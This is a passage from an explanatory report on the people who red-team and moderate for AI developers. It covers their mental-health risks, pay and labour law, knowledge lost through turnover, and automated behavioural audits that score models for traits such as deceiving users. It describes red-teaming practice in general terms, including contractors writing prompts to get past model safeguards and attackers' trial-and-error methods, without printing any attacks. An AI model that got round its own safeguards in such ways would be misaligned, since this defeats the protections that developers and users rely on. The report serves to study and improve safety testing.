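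Survey researchers, who have been looking for invented interviews for much longer, have had mixed results. The World Bank's *When Bad People Do Good Surveys* describes nine ways to detect cheating by interviewers, but only two proved useful in a large South African survey. One looked for unnatural patterns in the first digits of numbers. The other compared people's body measurements with those from the previous round, which an interviewer who made up a visit wouldn't know. Mixing in replies that the developer has already graded works in a similar way, as long as they look like all the others and raters don't share the answers.

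Most of these checks compare the tester's work with the instructions, so a tester who follows an incomplete list perfectly gets a perfect score. Anthropic's reviewers had 20 labels for the harms they read about and still often needed "Other". The developer of a health chatbot could look for harms missing from its list by giving a doctor who has never seen the list 200 conversations that testers marked harmless. At 15 minutes each, the review would take 50 hours. At the $180 an hour that Handshake advertises for medical work, it would cost $9,000 plus the vendor's share.

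## Protecting the people who test

Rereading 200 conversations about insulin probably won't harm a doctor, but other testers spend their days with material about torture, suicide and child abuse. Psychologists have hardly studied what this does to them. Most of the evidence is about content moderators, and according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025), only a few recent studies have measured moderators' well-being, and researchers don't agree on what to measure.

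### How many moderators become ill?

Ruth Spence of Middlesex University and colleagues carried out one of the first large surveys, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They found moderators through professional contacts and social media, and 188 answered ten questions about their distress over the past week. Of these, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 6.9% in the healthy range. Pendse and colleagues misreport this result as 93.1% having moderate to severe distress. That figure covers everyone outside the healthy range, including the roughly 40% whose scores were slightly raised but still below the usual threshold for a clinical problem.

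People who were suffering had more reason to fill in a questionnaire about suffering, so even 34.6% may be too high for moderators in general. But the survey probably missed people who had already quit because of the job. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reduced the first problem by surveying a single company, where 160 of about 200 moderators replied. Of those who replied, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. But the company's moderators were younger and mostly in Asia, and half saw something distressing less than once a week, so we can't attribute the whole difference to who chose to reply.

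Questionnaires can also count too many people as ill. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) assessed 19 American moderators for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition marked by unwanted memories and constant alertness after a terrible experience. Five (26.3%) scored above the questionnaire cut-off, but trained clinical interviewers diagnosed only one (5.3%).

The interviewers also assessed 26 data labellers and technical support workers on similar salaries. They found a current mood disorder, such as depression, in three of the moderators and in none of the comparison group. Eleven of the moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the others. But nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, and three months later the two groups no longer differed in current mood disorders. The interviewers found excessive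 drinking among the support workers, not the moderators.

Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in countries such as India and the Philippines. Of these moderators, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5% above the one for depression. About half of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma probably had PTSD, though the paper at one point applies that figure to the whole sample.

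The most alarming numbers come from lawsuits. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that the head of mental health services at a Nairobi hospital had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. A doctor's diagnosis is better evidence of a person's condition than a questionnaire, but these diagnoses don't give a rate for moderators as a whole, because people who felt fine had little reason to sue. If 500 people had worked at the site over the years, 140 would be 28% of them, or 14% if 1,000 had. Either figure would be a minimum, since some people who fell ill may not have joined the case.

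Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle an American lawsuit by moderators. Casey Newton reported in The Verge that the deal covered 11,250 people, who would each receive at least $1,000, and more if they had a diagnosis. Lawyers expected that as many as half might qualify for the extra money, though the money itself gave people a reason to seek a diagnosis. The settlement averages about $4,600 a person before legal fees, but this is a poor guide to how much harm the work did because it reflects what both sides would accept to avoid a trial.

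### Playing the offender

Moderators can tell themselves that somebody else made the material, but red-teamers have to invent it. Researchers worry that this causes moral injury, the guilt or shame people can feel after acting against their own values. The idea comes from research on soldiers. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which American veterans who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence the veterans had seen.

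The comparison is loose because red-teamers don't hurt anyone. A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she got an answer wrong. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, which is how most chatbots reply to red-teamers.

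In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). One tester read white supremacists' blogs to learn how they write, then brought that language back to the team. The researchers concluded that the better people were at making a model produce something harmful, the worse they could feel about themselves.

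Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming, and the conclusion rests on what they said in interviews, not on a measured relationship between skill and guilt. The researchers later presented their findings to 14 content workers, who gave moral injury some of the weakest support of the eleven problems listed. But only one of the 14 described their role as testing AI, so the others may never have had to play an offender. The red-teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while most of the whole group spent 30 to 40, so a full-time red-teamer might feel worse.

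Red-teaming distresses some testers, but the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study said they enjoyed the job, perhaps because they could choose what to attack. Testers who have to play a child abuser all day don't have that choice.

Pendse and colleagues divide red teaming into four kinds of strain and look for a profession that has learned to cope with each:

| Profession | Shared strain | Practices a red team could borrow |
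|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing someone cruel | Step out of the role after each session, discuss it with colleagues, and keep a separate account for testing |
| Therapists | Facing harms that never run out | Give each person a variety of cases |
| Conflict photographers | Recording horrors in detail | Learn one's own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines |
| Content moderators | Seeing similar things again and again | Keep an emotional distance at work without going numb at home |

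The comparison with actors is a good source of ideas for protecting red-teamers, but it isn't evidence that those ideas work. Actors usually work with a cast and know when the run will end, while a gig worker may play a predator alone at home and start the next scene a minute later. Actors also have unions, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could form a similar organization across companies to bargain for paid debriefing time and health insurance.

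Guides for journalists recommend imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen, and Pendse and colleagues pass this advice on to red-teamers. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in *No Evidence of Protection*. They had 202 online workers judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, and told about half of the workers, chosen at random, to imagine the glass. This made no detectable difference to unwanted memories, anxiety or mood. The participants weren't professional moderators and did the task only once, so the technique might still help with long practice, but developers shouldn't rely on it for protection.

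### Testing for insults to one's own group

Developers that look for bigotry in a model often want testers from the group it might insult, because outsiders can miss subtle slights. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, examined how this work affects the testers. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans regard as less able. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini disparage people like them.

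The participants judged that 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were unclear. They built scenes from discrimination they had experienced or heard about, and when a reply hurt in a familiar way, they took it as a sign to push further. Most improved quickly after their first success. But no outsiders did the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that insiders find more.

The researchers measured the participants' state of mind before and after the task. Distress rose with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.08, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Participants also became more conscious of prejudice and thought less of their group's standing, though their personal self-esteem stayed about the same. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One of the five described a pounding heart and a tendency to accept the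 insults instead of disputing them.

Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes, and most were willing to take part again. They felt proud of exposing the model's prejudice and hoped their work would protect others. Both success and failure could hurt. One participant said, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry." Another, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of having repeatedly presented regional students as inferior for nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest that red teams should also count a model's good replies as achievements, so that testers don't have to hope the model will produce insults.

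Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of provoking insults from the effect of reading them or of concentrating hard for 45 minutes. The second measurement came before the participants' breathing exercise and debriefing, so the results don't show whether these calmed anyone or how long the distress lasted. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma, and a counselling psychologist watched over the sessions, so testers who work without such precautions could fare worse.

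The experiment also suggests that protecting testers can conflict with getting good results. If feeling hurt helps people find a model's worst replies, advice to stay detached could make them less effective. Limiting how often they test avoids this problem. A red-teamer who spoke to Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid "a team full of white guys" but warned that repeatedly seeing insults to one's own group can have a long-term effect. A developer would be ignoring that warning if it asked its only two Black testers to handle every test for racism.

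### Covalen's testers in Ireland

Covalen, an outsourcing firm in Dublin, employs people to moderate content and work on AI for Meta. In July 2025 The Journal, an Irish news site, reported on Covalen staff who tested Meta's models on child abuse and suicide. In September 2026 a woman who had done AI work there for 14 months gave a similar account in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*. She said the workers had to "think like a predator", and that she wrote prompts and replies to teach models what is allowed on subjects including self-harm, eating disorders and child exploitation.

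Meta's spokesperson referred the newspaper to an article about the accuracy of its AI moderation. The company added that people would always help review the most severe material, such as child exploitation and threats of suicide. That addresses her warning that AI alone won't keep children safe, but not how the work affects the people who do it. As AI takes over the milder cases, the remaining reviewers could see a higher proportion of the worst ones.

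Other contractors on a Covalen project had to take the role of the victim. Hundreds of them created accounts as under-18s and sent prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which relays an investigation by WIRED. A single round, finished in August 2025, included more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED saw a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, hundreds of which dealt with suicide and self-harm.

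eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* reports that Meta defended the project as a way to compare chatbots' safety. Parents would want to know whether a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, and someone has to test for that. But repeatedly writing as that teenager may be distressing in a different way from writing as an offender, and researchers haven't compared the two.

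These accounts show that the role-playing that worries researchers was part of ordinary contract work at Covalen, though they don't show how many workers became ill. Some workers may also have found it hard to refuse. The Irish Examiner notes that a migrant on a general employment permit who loses a job in Ireland has six months to find another. Turning down an assignment could therefore put such a worker's permission to stay in the country at risk, as well as their wages.

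### Which protections help

A warning helps most when people can act on it. Kim and colleagues told participants what they might read and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. One of the 20 stopped, ten minutes before the end. Several of the content workers who spoke to Zhang and colleagues had received vaguer warnings, and one had expected "a really easy job". Even a careful employer can't describe everything in advance, because nobody knows what the model will say. Testers therefore need to be able to stop mid-conversation as well as refuse a task beforehand.

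Limiting hours is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't show what the limit should be. In both of Spence's surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day were worse off than those who saw it less often. In the second, they scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of distress. Yet Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours and symptoms, perhaps because most of the moderators they studied spent about four hours a day or less on such material. Rotation to easier work should also help by reducing exposure, but these studies didn't test it.

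Software for reducing exposure has had disappointing results. Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey, but McDonough and colleagues cite an experiment, run by some of their own group, in which this failed to reduce harm. They also describe a test in which moderators who looked at pictures of things like baby animals during their breaks ended up more stressed. Blurring can't protect red-teamers from text they have to write themselves. The nearest equivalent for them is a list of prompts that someone else wrote. One tester told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". However, a tester who only sends prepared prompts can't follow up on a surprising reply.

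The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing service were no less distressed overall than those who didn't, but they had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Such comparisons can understate any benefit, because the people who most need help are the most likely to seek it. Four in ten of the moderators thought the service had improved their mental health.

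People who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed than those who didn't. We can't tell whether the worry caused the distress or the reverse, but either way a counsellor independent of the employer seems a better choice. Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators avoid counselling because they fear traumatising the counsellor, so it also makes sense to hire someone who knows what the job involves. Everyone who answered Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. One content worker found the sessions a waste because the rules forbade talking about problems outside work.

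There is less evidence for general resilience training. McDonough and colleagues describe a three-month programme for moderators after which burnout was unchanged and resilience had fallen slightly.

Support from colleagues looks more promising. In Spence's first survey, moderators were less distressed if they could talk to colleagues about difficult material or heard how their work helped users. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors and guilt about taking breaks, seeing distressing material more often no longer predicted distress. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had worse symptoms. An NDA that stops testers from talking about their work could therefore harm their health. These are correlations, and people who feel ill may withdraw from their colleagues. But letting testers talk to each other and telling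 them whether the developer fixed what they found would take so little effort that both seem worth doing anyway.

### Why gig workers often go without

Most of these measures depend on testers having stable jobs. More than three-quarters of the respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were full-time employees, and one contractor they interviewed said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors".

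*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes less secure workers. It draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers, who do jobs such as rating search results and training AI. The survey respondents' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about paying their bills. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, though others may have had it through a spouse or a public programme.

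A union's survey may attract people with grievances, so these figures might exaggerate how bad conditions are. Red teaming can also pay much better, judging by the median of $90 an hour in vendors' adverts. But a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee many hours of paid work. About a quarter of those surveyed spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for such time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits unpaid for another eight makes $11.76 an hour overall. At that rate, they would have to work and wait for nearly 13 hours to pay for one $150 therapy session.

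Workers who opt out also lose pay. Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* reports that Scale AI told AFP it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers an anonymous hotline. Workers suing the company say it exposed them to traumatising content without adequate safeguards, and some had to discuss suicide and murder with a chatbot. Both accounts could be accurate, because the right to stop is of little use to someone who needs the money. A worker on $15 an hour who turns down four hours of violent tasks loses $60 that week and may wonder whether the platform will offer her fewer tasks in future.

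Exposure limits can also fail even when everyone follows them. A vendor might limit a tester to two hours of violent material a day, but she could do another two hours for a second vendor in the evening. Neither vendor would know, and her NDAs may discourage her from telling them. Gig workers may also have no colleagues to talk to when a project ends within days and nobody on it knows the others' names.

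Some developers set rules for their vendors. Anthropic told AFP that it requires subcontractors to follow standards on the wellbeing of people who handle sensitive content and to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said that its rules cover workplace safety and fair pay, and that it acts when a vendor breaks them. These rules could cover gig workers who have no employer to protect them. But neither company told AFP how often it checks that vendors comply, and many gig workers don't know which developer to complain to.

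### The law on platform work

In October 2024 the European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive, which gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. When the facts show that a platform controls how somebody works, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can then claim rights such as sick pay under their country's law. Platforms must also assess whether their automated systems put employees' mental health at risk, and a human must make any decision to close a worker's account.

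Leïla Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped to pass the directive, complained to AFP that it doesn't mention click workers, the people who do small online tasks to train AI. Its definition of platform work includes work done online, so many of them could benefit. But the directive applies only to work done in the EU. A red-teamer in Lyon might gain the right to paid leave, while one working on the same project for the same vendor in Nairobi would gain nothing. Even in Lyon, someone has to claim employee status, and a tester whose project lasts a week is unlikely to go to court over it. Staff of outsourcing firms such as Covalen have less to gain because they are usually employees already.

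The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, decided in 2025 to draw up a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention agreed then couldn't be in force yet, because ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them. It would bind only the countries that ratify it. Rojas reports that Kenya has no law on data annotation. The country's Data Labelers Association has been asking platforms to accept a code of conduct that includes employment contracts, breaks, and psychological support for people who see harmful content.

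A developer could put similar terms into its contract with a vendor now. Suppose it hires ten gig workers to red-team a model for 100 hours each at $50 an hour, for a total of $50,000. Giving each tester six paid hours to talk the work over with the others would add $3,000. Four sessions each with an independent counsellor, at $150 a session, would add $6,000. Paying each tester for up to ten hours of tasks they refuse or abandon would add at most $5,000. Together these terms would add at most $14,000, or 28% of the testers' original pay. The developer could instead spend that $14,000 on 280 more hours of red teaming, but the testers would then lose pay if they stopped.

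## Keeping what testers learn

A red-teamer who has spent 100 hours with a model knows more about it than she has put in her reports. She may have a sense of which subjects tend to get careless answers, or remember an odd reply she never had time to look into. When her contract ends, the developer loses whatever isn't in the reports, unless a colleague has learned it from her.

Much of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skill or understanding that a person has but can't fully write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. Most cyclists can't state the rule they follow to keep their balance, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

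### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven of them and at five laboratories in North America. Someone who had already built a TEA laser could build the simpler version in a few days. But several of the people Collins interviewed had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had got it working.

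The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between them. Even then, attempts often failed because the advisers didn't know which details mattered. One laser depended for its success on a property of its transformer that scientists then thought insignificant, and an expert from the Canadian laboratory recognised this only from earlier experience. Another laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes to the precise curve its advisers seemed to require. Elsewhere, one team filed its electrodes roughly into shape and another used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

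Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and scientists admitted answering visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contained enough for someone else to build the device. So the early failures don't prove that the skill couldn't be written down. But Commoncog, a website about expertise, quotes Collins's later conclusion that scientists who relied on papers failed even when the papers included machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers.

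Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge broadly, as abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that have not been, or cannot be, written down. A developer can pay testers to write down what they haven't yet recorded, but if they can't put it into writing, the developer has to put them in touch with the people who will do the job next.

### What a log leaves out

The log of a red-teaming session is a more complete record than a paper about a laser, because it contains everything the tester typed and every reply. Anyone with access to the model can send the same prompts again. The model may answer differently, but the developer still has a record of the attack after the tester leaves.

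A log is much less useful for finding the next weakness. Suppose a doctor testing a health chatbot suspects that it is less reliable when a patient has two illnesses. She asks about diabetes with kidney disease and gets a reply that is correct but oddly vague. She drops two other ideas for lack of time, then asks about diabetes with asthma, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The log records the asthma reply as a failure and the kidney reply as harmless, but it doesn't include her suspicion or the ideas she dropped. If nobody talks to her, the developer may correct the advice on asthma and leave the general fault in place.

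*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes in detail how people arrive at such hunches. It draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time and for fun. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The participants relied heavily on intuition and trial and error. One spoke of making "snap judgments about what techniques will work", and another of getting trapped for an hour or two in a kind of trance. A few disliked the word "toolbox", because people usually know what a tool will do before they pick it up. Most attacks took between 15 minutes and an afternoon, and the attackers usually planned as they went along.

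Most participants had no organised way of recording their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should have one. One kept track of progress "internally in my brain" and in disorganised notes. Participants learned from each other by swapping screenshots and ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Slack and Discord. Even professionals did this. One red team had begun with an academic framework for attacking AI, but when it moved on to systems that produce text, it started over and collected tricks as Twitter users did.

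The researchers looked for people who were already active in these online discussions, so their interviewees probably share more freely than most red-teamers. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time, and a vendor's software may now record every prompt automatically. But a gig worker under an NDA can't post a model's puzzling reply on Twitter and ask what others make of it, so she lacks the main way these attackers learned.

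Some of the skill is easy to write down. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study planned tests with a spreadsheet that paired approaches with groups a model might insult, much as Scale's staff pair attackers' capabilities with their tactics. The study also found that particular techniques went out of date faster than general strategies. Old prompts therefore become less useful as developers fix the weaknesses, but the reasoning behind them may still apply to the next model.

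### What moderators knew

Companies can also fail to use their contractors' knowledge while the contractors still work for them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, found signs of this when it studied content moderation in languages that technology companies have neglected.

For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed six current and former moderators from North Africa and six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at large platforms. Moderators had to judge posts from anywhere in the Arab world, although one word can mean a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. TikTok had different rules for different parts of the region, which its moderators found so unclear that some experienced ones wrote a list of interpretations for new colleagues. One moderator also described updating a spreadsheet of slurs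 and of organisations' names and flags. These workers wrote down part of what they knew while they were judged on speed and accuracy.

Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, found a similar problem in East Africa, where "shoga" can mean a friend in Tanzania but is more likely to mean a gay man in Kenya. Outsourcing firms in Nairobi hired almost exclusively Kenyans to judge posts from across the region. One former moderator recalled asking a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan, about Tanzanian posts. The analyst would say to make a decision and discuss it later in training, but moderators who guessed wrong still lost points. Moderators who noticed gaps in the firm's knowledge therefore had little reason to point them out.

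The people who wrote the rules often knew less. For *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur compared moderation in four languages and found that many of the policy staff they interviewed had no expertise in the languages of their regions. A policy lead at an American company said the team considered tailoring enforcement to a language only in a crisis or under government pressure. Tamil speakers complained that platforms tolerated caste-based harassment because the companies' rules, written in the United States, didn't mention it. Some online forums avoided this problem by letting moderators tell policy teams when a rule didn't work properly in Tamil.

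JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million daily users, goes further and has moderators from each country judge that country's posts. A company the size of Meta might find this method much harder to organise.

These studies, which rest on interviews, show that companies had people without local knowledge write local rules while paying other people who had some of it. None follows a particular piece of knowledge from a moderator to a policy team or counts the errors that better communication would have prevented.

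AI developers can do the same with experts. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan interviewed developers whose systems depended on data from field workers in areas such as health care. The developers tended to treat these workers as data collectors rather than experts. They complained that the workers were lazy or didn't follow instructions, and used surveillance and game-like rewards to get better data. A doctor who is only allowed to mark a chatbot's replies "safe" or "unsafe", and not to explain why it keeps making a mistake, is in much the same position.

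### Gradual turnover

Even a developer that asks the right questions has to ask them before testers leave. Suppose a vendor has 50 red-teamers and 8% leave each month. After a year, 0.92¹², or about 37%, of the original team remains, which is 18 people. The vendor has to hire about 48 people during the year to keep the team at full strength. If each newcomer needs a month of training, as many of the North African moderators did, about four of the 50 are in training at any time.

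These figures are invented and assume that everyone is equally likely to leave. If newcomers are more likely to leave, more of the experienced testers will remain. Whether the team forgets a weakness also depends on how many testers knew about it. The next table gives the chance that at least one tester who knows about a weakness is still on the team a year later.

| Testers who know about it | If 2% leave each month | If 8% leave each month |
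|---|---|---|
| One | 78% | 37% |
| Two | 95% | 60% |
| Three | 99% | 75% |

A team with high turnover can therefore remember a lot if its members talk to each other. But the calculation also assumes that people leave independently, whereas the whole team leaves at once when a client ends a contract.

### Covalen and other sudden endings

In April 2026 Covalen, the Dublin outsourcing firm whose staff tested Meta's models, told workers that 720 jobs were at risk. The Journal reported that more than 500 of these were in AI annotation and the rest in content moderation, quality analysis and management. The annotators checked the models' output against Meta's rules on dangerous and illegal content, according to WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’*. Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026) adds that workers also wrote prompts meant to get past the models'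 safeguards. Many of the people at risk were therefore doing safety testing.

A worker who attended the meeting told The Journal that managers blamed a change in "business conditions" and stressed that the cuts had nothing to do with performance. Meta said it would rely less on outside vendors as it used more advanced AI to enforce the rules on its platforms. That explains the cuts in moderation better than the cuts in annotation, since Meta was still building AI models that somebody would have to check. The Communications Workers' Union, which represents hundreds of the staff, said Meta was cutting jobs and vendor contracts to pay for its AI spending.

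Eurofound, an EU agency, puts the firm's Dublin workforce at about 2,000 in *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), so 720 jobs would be 36% of it. Covalen had already announced cuts in late 2025. Eurofound puts those at 300 jobs, while The Journal reported 400 at risk. These are all announced figures, and fewer people may have eventually left.

The union also wanted Meta to drop the six-month "cooling-off" period required before people can move from one of its vendors to another. Such a rule keeps experienced testers away from the models they know best. By the time they can return, Meta may have replaced those models.

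Companies have also cut larger teams all at once. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* ("TikTok and Meta dismantle their moderation teams in Europe"; Israel, 2026), a report for the French news site Mediapart, describes cuts in Ireland and Spain as platforms turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere.

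The work can also go to a new contractor without the people who know how to do it. When Sama stopped moderating for Meta in early 2023, more than 180 moderators lost their jobs. Another firm, Majorel, took over the contract for a time but, according to Elswah, recruited new moderators instead of hiring Sama's. Sama's labellers and some of the data workers interviewed by 凤凰网 found that AI projects can end just as abruptly.

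None of these reports examines what the workers knew that their clients didn't, so the size of the loss is a matter of inference.

### How much is really lost?

The loss may be smaller than the layoffs suggest, partly because a vendor can learn more than any one of its clients. A red-teamer who has worked on several developers' models may recognise a fault that all of them share, while a developer's employees mostly see their own company's models. NDAs stop her from passing on the details, but she keeps her sense of where models go wrong. That experience also benefits the vendor's other clients, and a developer loses access to it if it changes vendors.

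Collins noticed that the most advanced British laser laboratory helped all the others, apparently because it had little to fear from competitors. The universities, which were more evenly matched, were more guarded with one another. A public body such as AISI could similarly help other AI testers, since it doesn't sell models, but developers would have to let it share what it learned.

Besides relying on what individuals remember, developers can run old attacks against new models, as OpenAI did with Gray Swan's, and train models to copy testers' decisions. Both methods preserve testers' judgement of cases they have already seen, but not ideas they never tried, such as a doctor's suspicion about a particular combination of illnesses.

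Employees leave too. Days before Covalen's announcement, Meta told its own staff it planned to cut about 10% of its workforce, around 8,000 jobs. An outsourcing firm whose testers stay for three years will probably retain more knowledge than a developer whose testers leave after one. Employees have an advantage because those who leave have usually worked alongside people who stay, but a developer can arrange that for contractors too.

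Some forgetting is useful. A tester with years of experience may keep looking for faults that developers fixed long ago, while a newcomer who hasn't heard that an attack "never works" may try it on a model where it does. Some departures also matter more than others. A developer would lose little if one of the testers who used templates in Anthropic's 2022 study left, but it could lose a lot if the only tester who understood a model's weakness in Tamil left.

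Nobody appears to have measured the loss directly in AI testing. Researchers could do so when a developer updates a model. The veterans who tested the old version would test the new one alongside two separate teams of newcomers with the same pay, hours and qualifications. One team of newcomers would get only the veterans' logs, while the other would also spend two days testing with the veterans. The developer could plant some weaknesses in advance, and the researchers would record how many of these and how many other serious faults each team found, and how long it took.

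If the newcomers with only the logs did as well as the veterans, developers could worry much less about turnover. If they did worse than the newcomers who had met the veterans, the gap would measure how much personal contact helps. Platforms could run a cheaper check by comparing moderators' error rates before and after a change of contractor. They would need to score both teams on the same posts, because the old contractor's auditors may have been more lenient than the new one's.

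### What it costs to keep knowledge

A developer can try the cheaper ways of keeping what testers learn without waiting for that study. If 20 testers split the 800 hours of gig work on the health chatbot equally, at $50 an hour, their pay would total $40,000. The table shows how much some precautions would add, before the vendor's share.

| Precaution | Extra paid time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
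| Joint sessions | Four hours for each tester | $4,000 |
| Debriefs | One hour for each tester, with a reviewer paid $90 an hour | $2,800 |
| Notes on failed attempts | Five minutes in every hour of testing | about $3,300 |
| A stable team | Five testers kept on for ten hours a month for a year | $30,000 |

Joint sessions let testers watch each other work and ask why a colleague changed the subject or gave up. They also spread knowledge among several people, so it isn't lost when one of them leaves. The sessions could also give testers the support from colleagues that seems to help moderators. But testers who share ideas early may all start looking in the same place, so it makes sense to let them test alone for a few days first.

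Asking "What did you learn?" in a debrief is unlikely to be enough, since the laser builders couldn't say which details mattered. After their first interview, Inie and colleagues prioritized a better method, asking people to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. Their recordings averaged about 57 minutes, so an hour for each tester is realistic. But somebody at the developer has to watch the recordings or read a summary. The developer also shouldn't leave debriefs until the end of a contract. Covalen's staff heard about the cuts in a short video meeting where, according to WIRED, they couldn't ask questions, and people who have just heard such news may not want to help.

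Notes on failed attempts can be brief. The doctor might write that she suspected a problem with patients who have two illnesses, got a vague answer about kidney disease, and ran out of time. The next tester would then know where to start. Such notes would also help an attacker, so the developer should keep them on its own systems. Testers who are paid only for successful attacks won't write about failures unless the developer pays for that time too.

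A stable team costs by far the most, because the developer pays testers between projects, when it may have little for them to do. It could save money by instead requiring some stability in the vendor's contract, such as a month's notice before the vendor moves an experienced tester and a week in which the replacement works alongside her. Keeping everyone would also lose the fresh perspective that made outsiders worth hiring. If the next project had five veterans and 15 newcomers, the developer could have the newcomers test alone for the first few days before joining the veterans, so that they don't start by looking only where the veterans have already looked.

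## Handing the testing to AI models

A developer that doesn't want to pay experienced testers between projects can give much of their work to AI models, which are available at any hour and avoid the problem of staff turnover.

### How one model tests another

Suppose the developer of the health chatbot wants to know whether it encourages patients to skip their medicine. An employee writes a short scenario in which a man with diabetes is tired of injections and hopes to hear that he can stop. A model turns this into a hundred variations with different illnesses, ages and moods. It then plays each patient for forty messages. Another model judges the conversations against written rules, summarises the results and picks out the conversations that a person should read.

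People still decide that encouraging patients to skip medicine is a harm worth looking for, and they write the first scenarios. They also need to check the judge's verdicts against their own on a sample of conversations. If the chatbot fails in three conversations out of a hundred, someone has to decide whether that should delay its release.

Anthropic calls its version of this an automated behavioural audit. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model probed the new model. The investigator could play the user, make up the results of the new model's actions, and return to an earlier point in a conversation to try something else. A judge model scored the sessions on several dozen qualities, such as deceiving users or helping with fraud. The older Claude Mythos 5 served as both investigator and judge, and a variant of it without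 safeguards served as a second investigator.

### How much developers have automated

The audit has grown quickly. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which summarizes the method as of April 2026, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. By September, Anthropic had increased these to 4,100 sessions and about 2,100 scenarios. If a person needed an hour for each of the 4,100 sessions, the audit would take about two years of full-time work and cost $205,000 at Mercor's rate of $50 an hour. But people wrote most of the scenarios used in those sessions.

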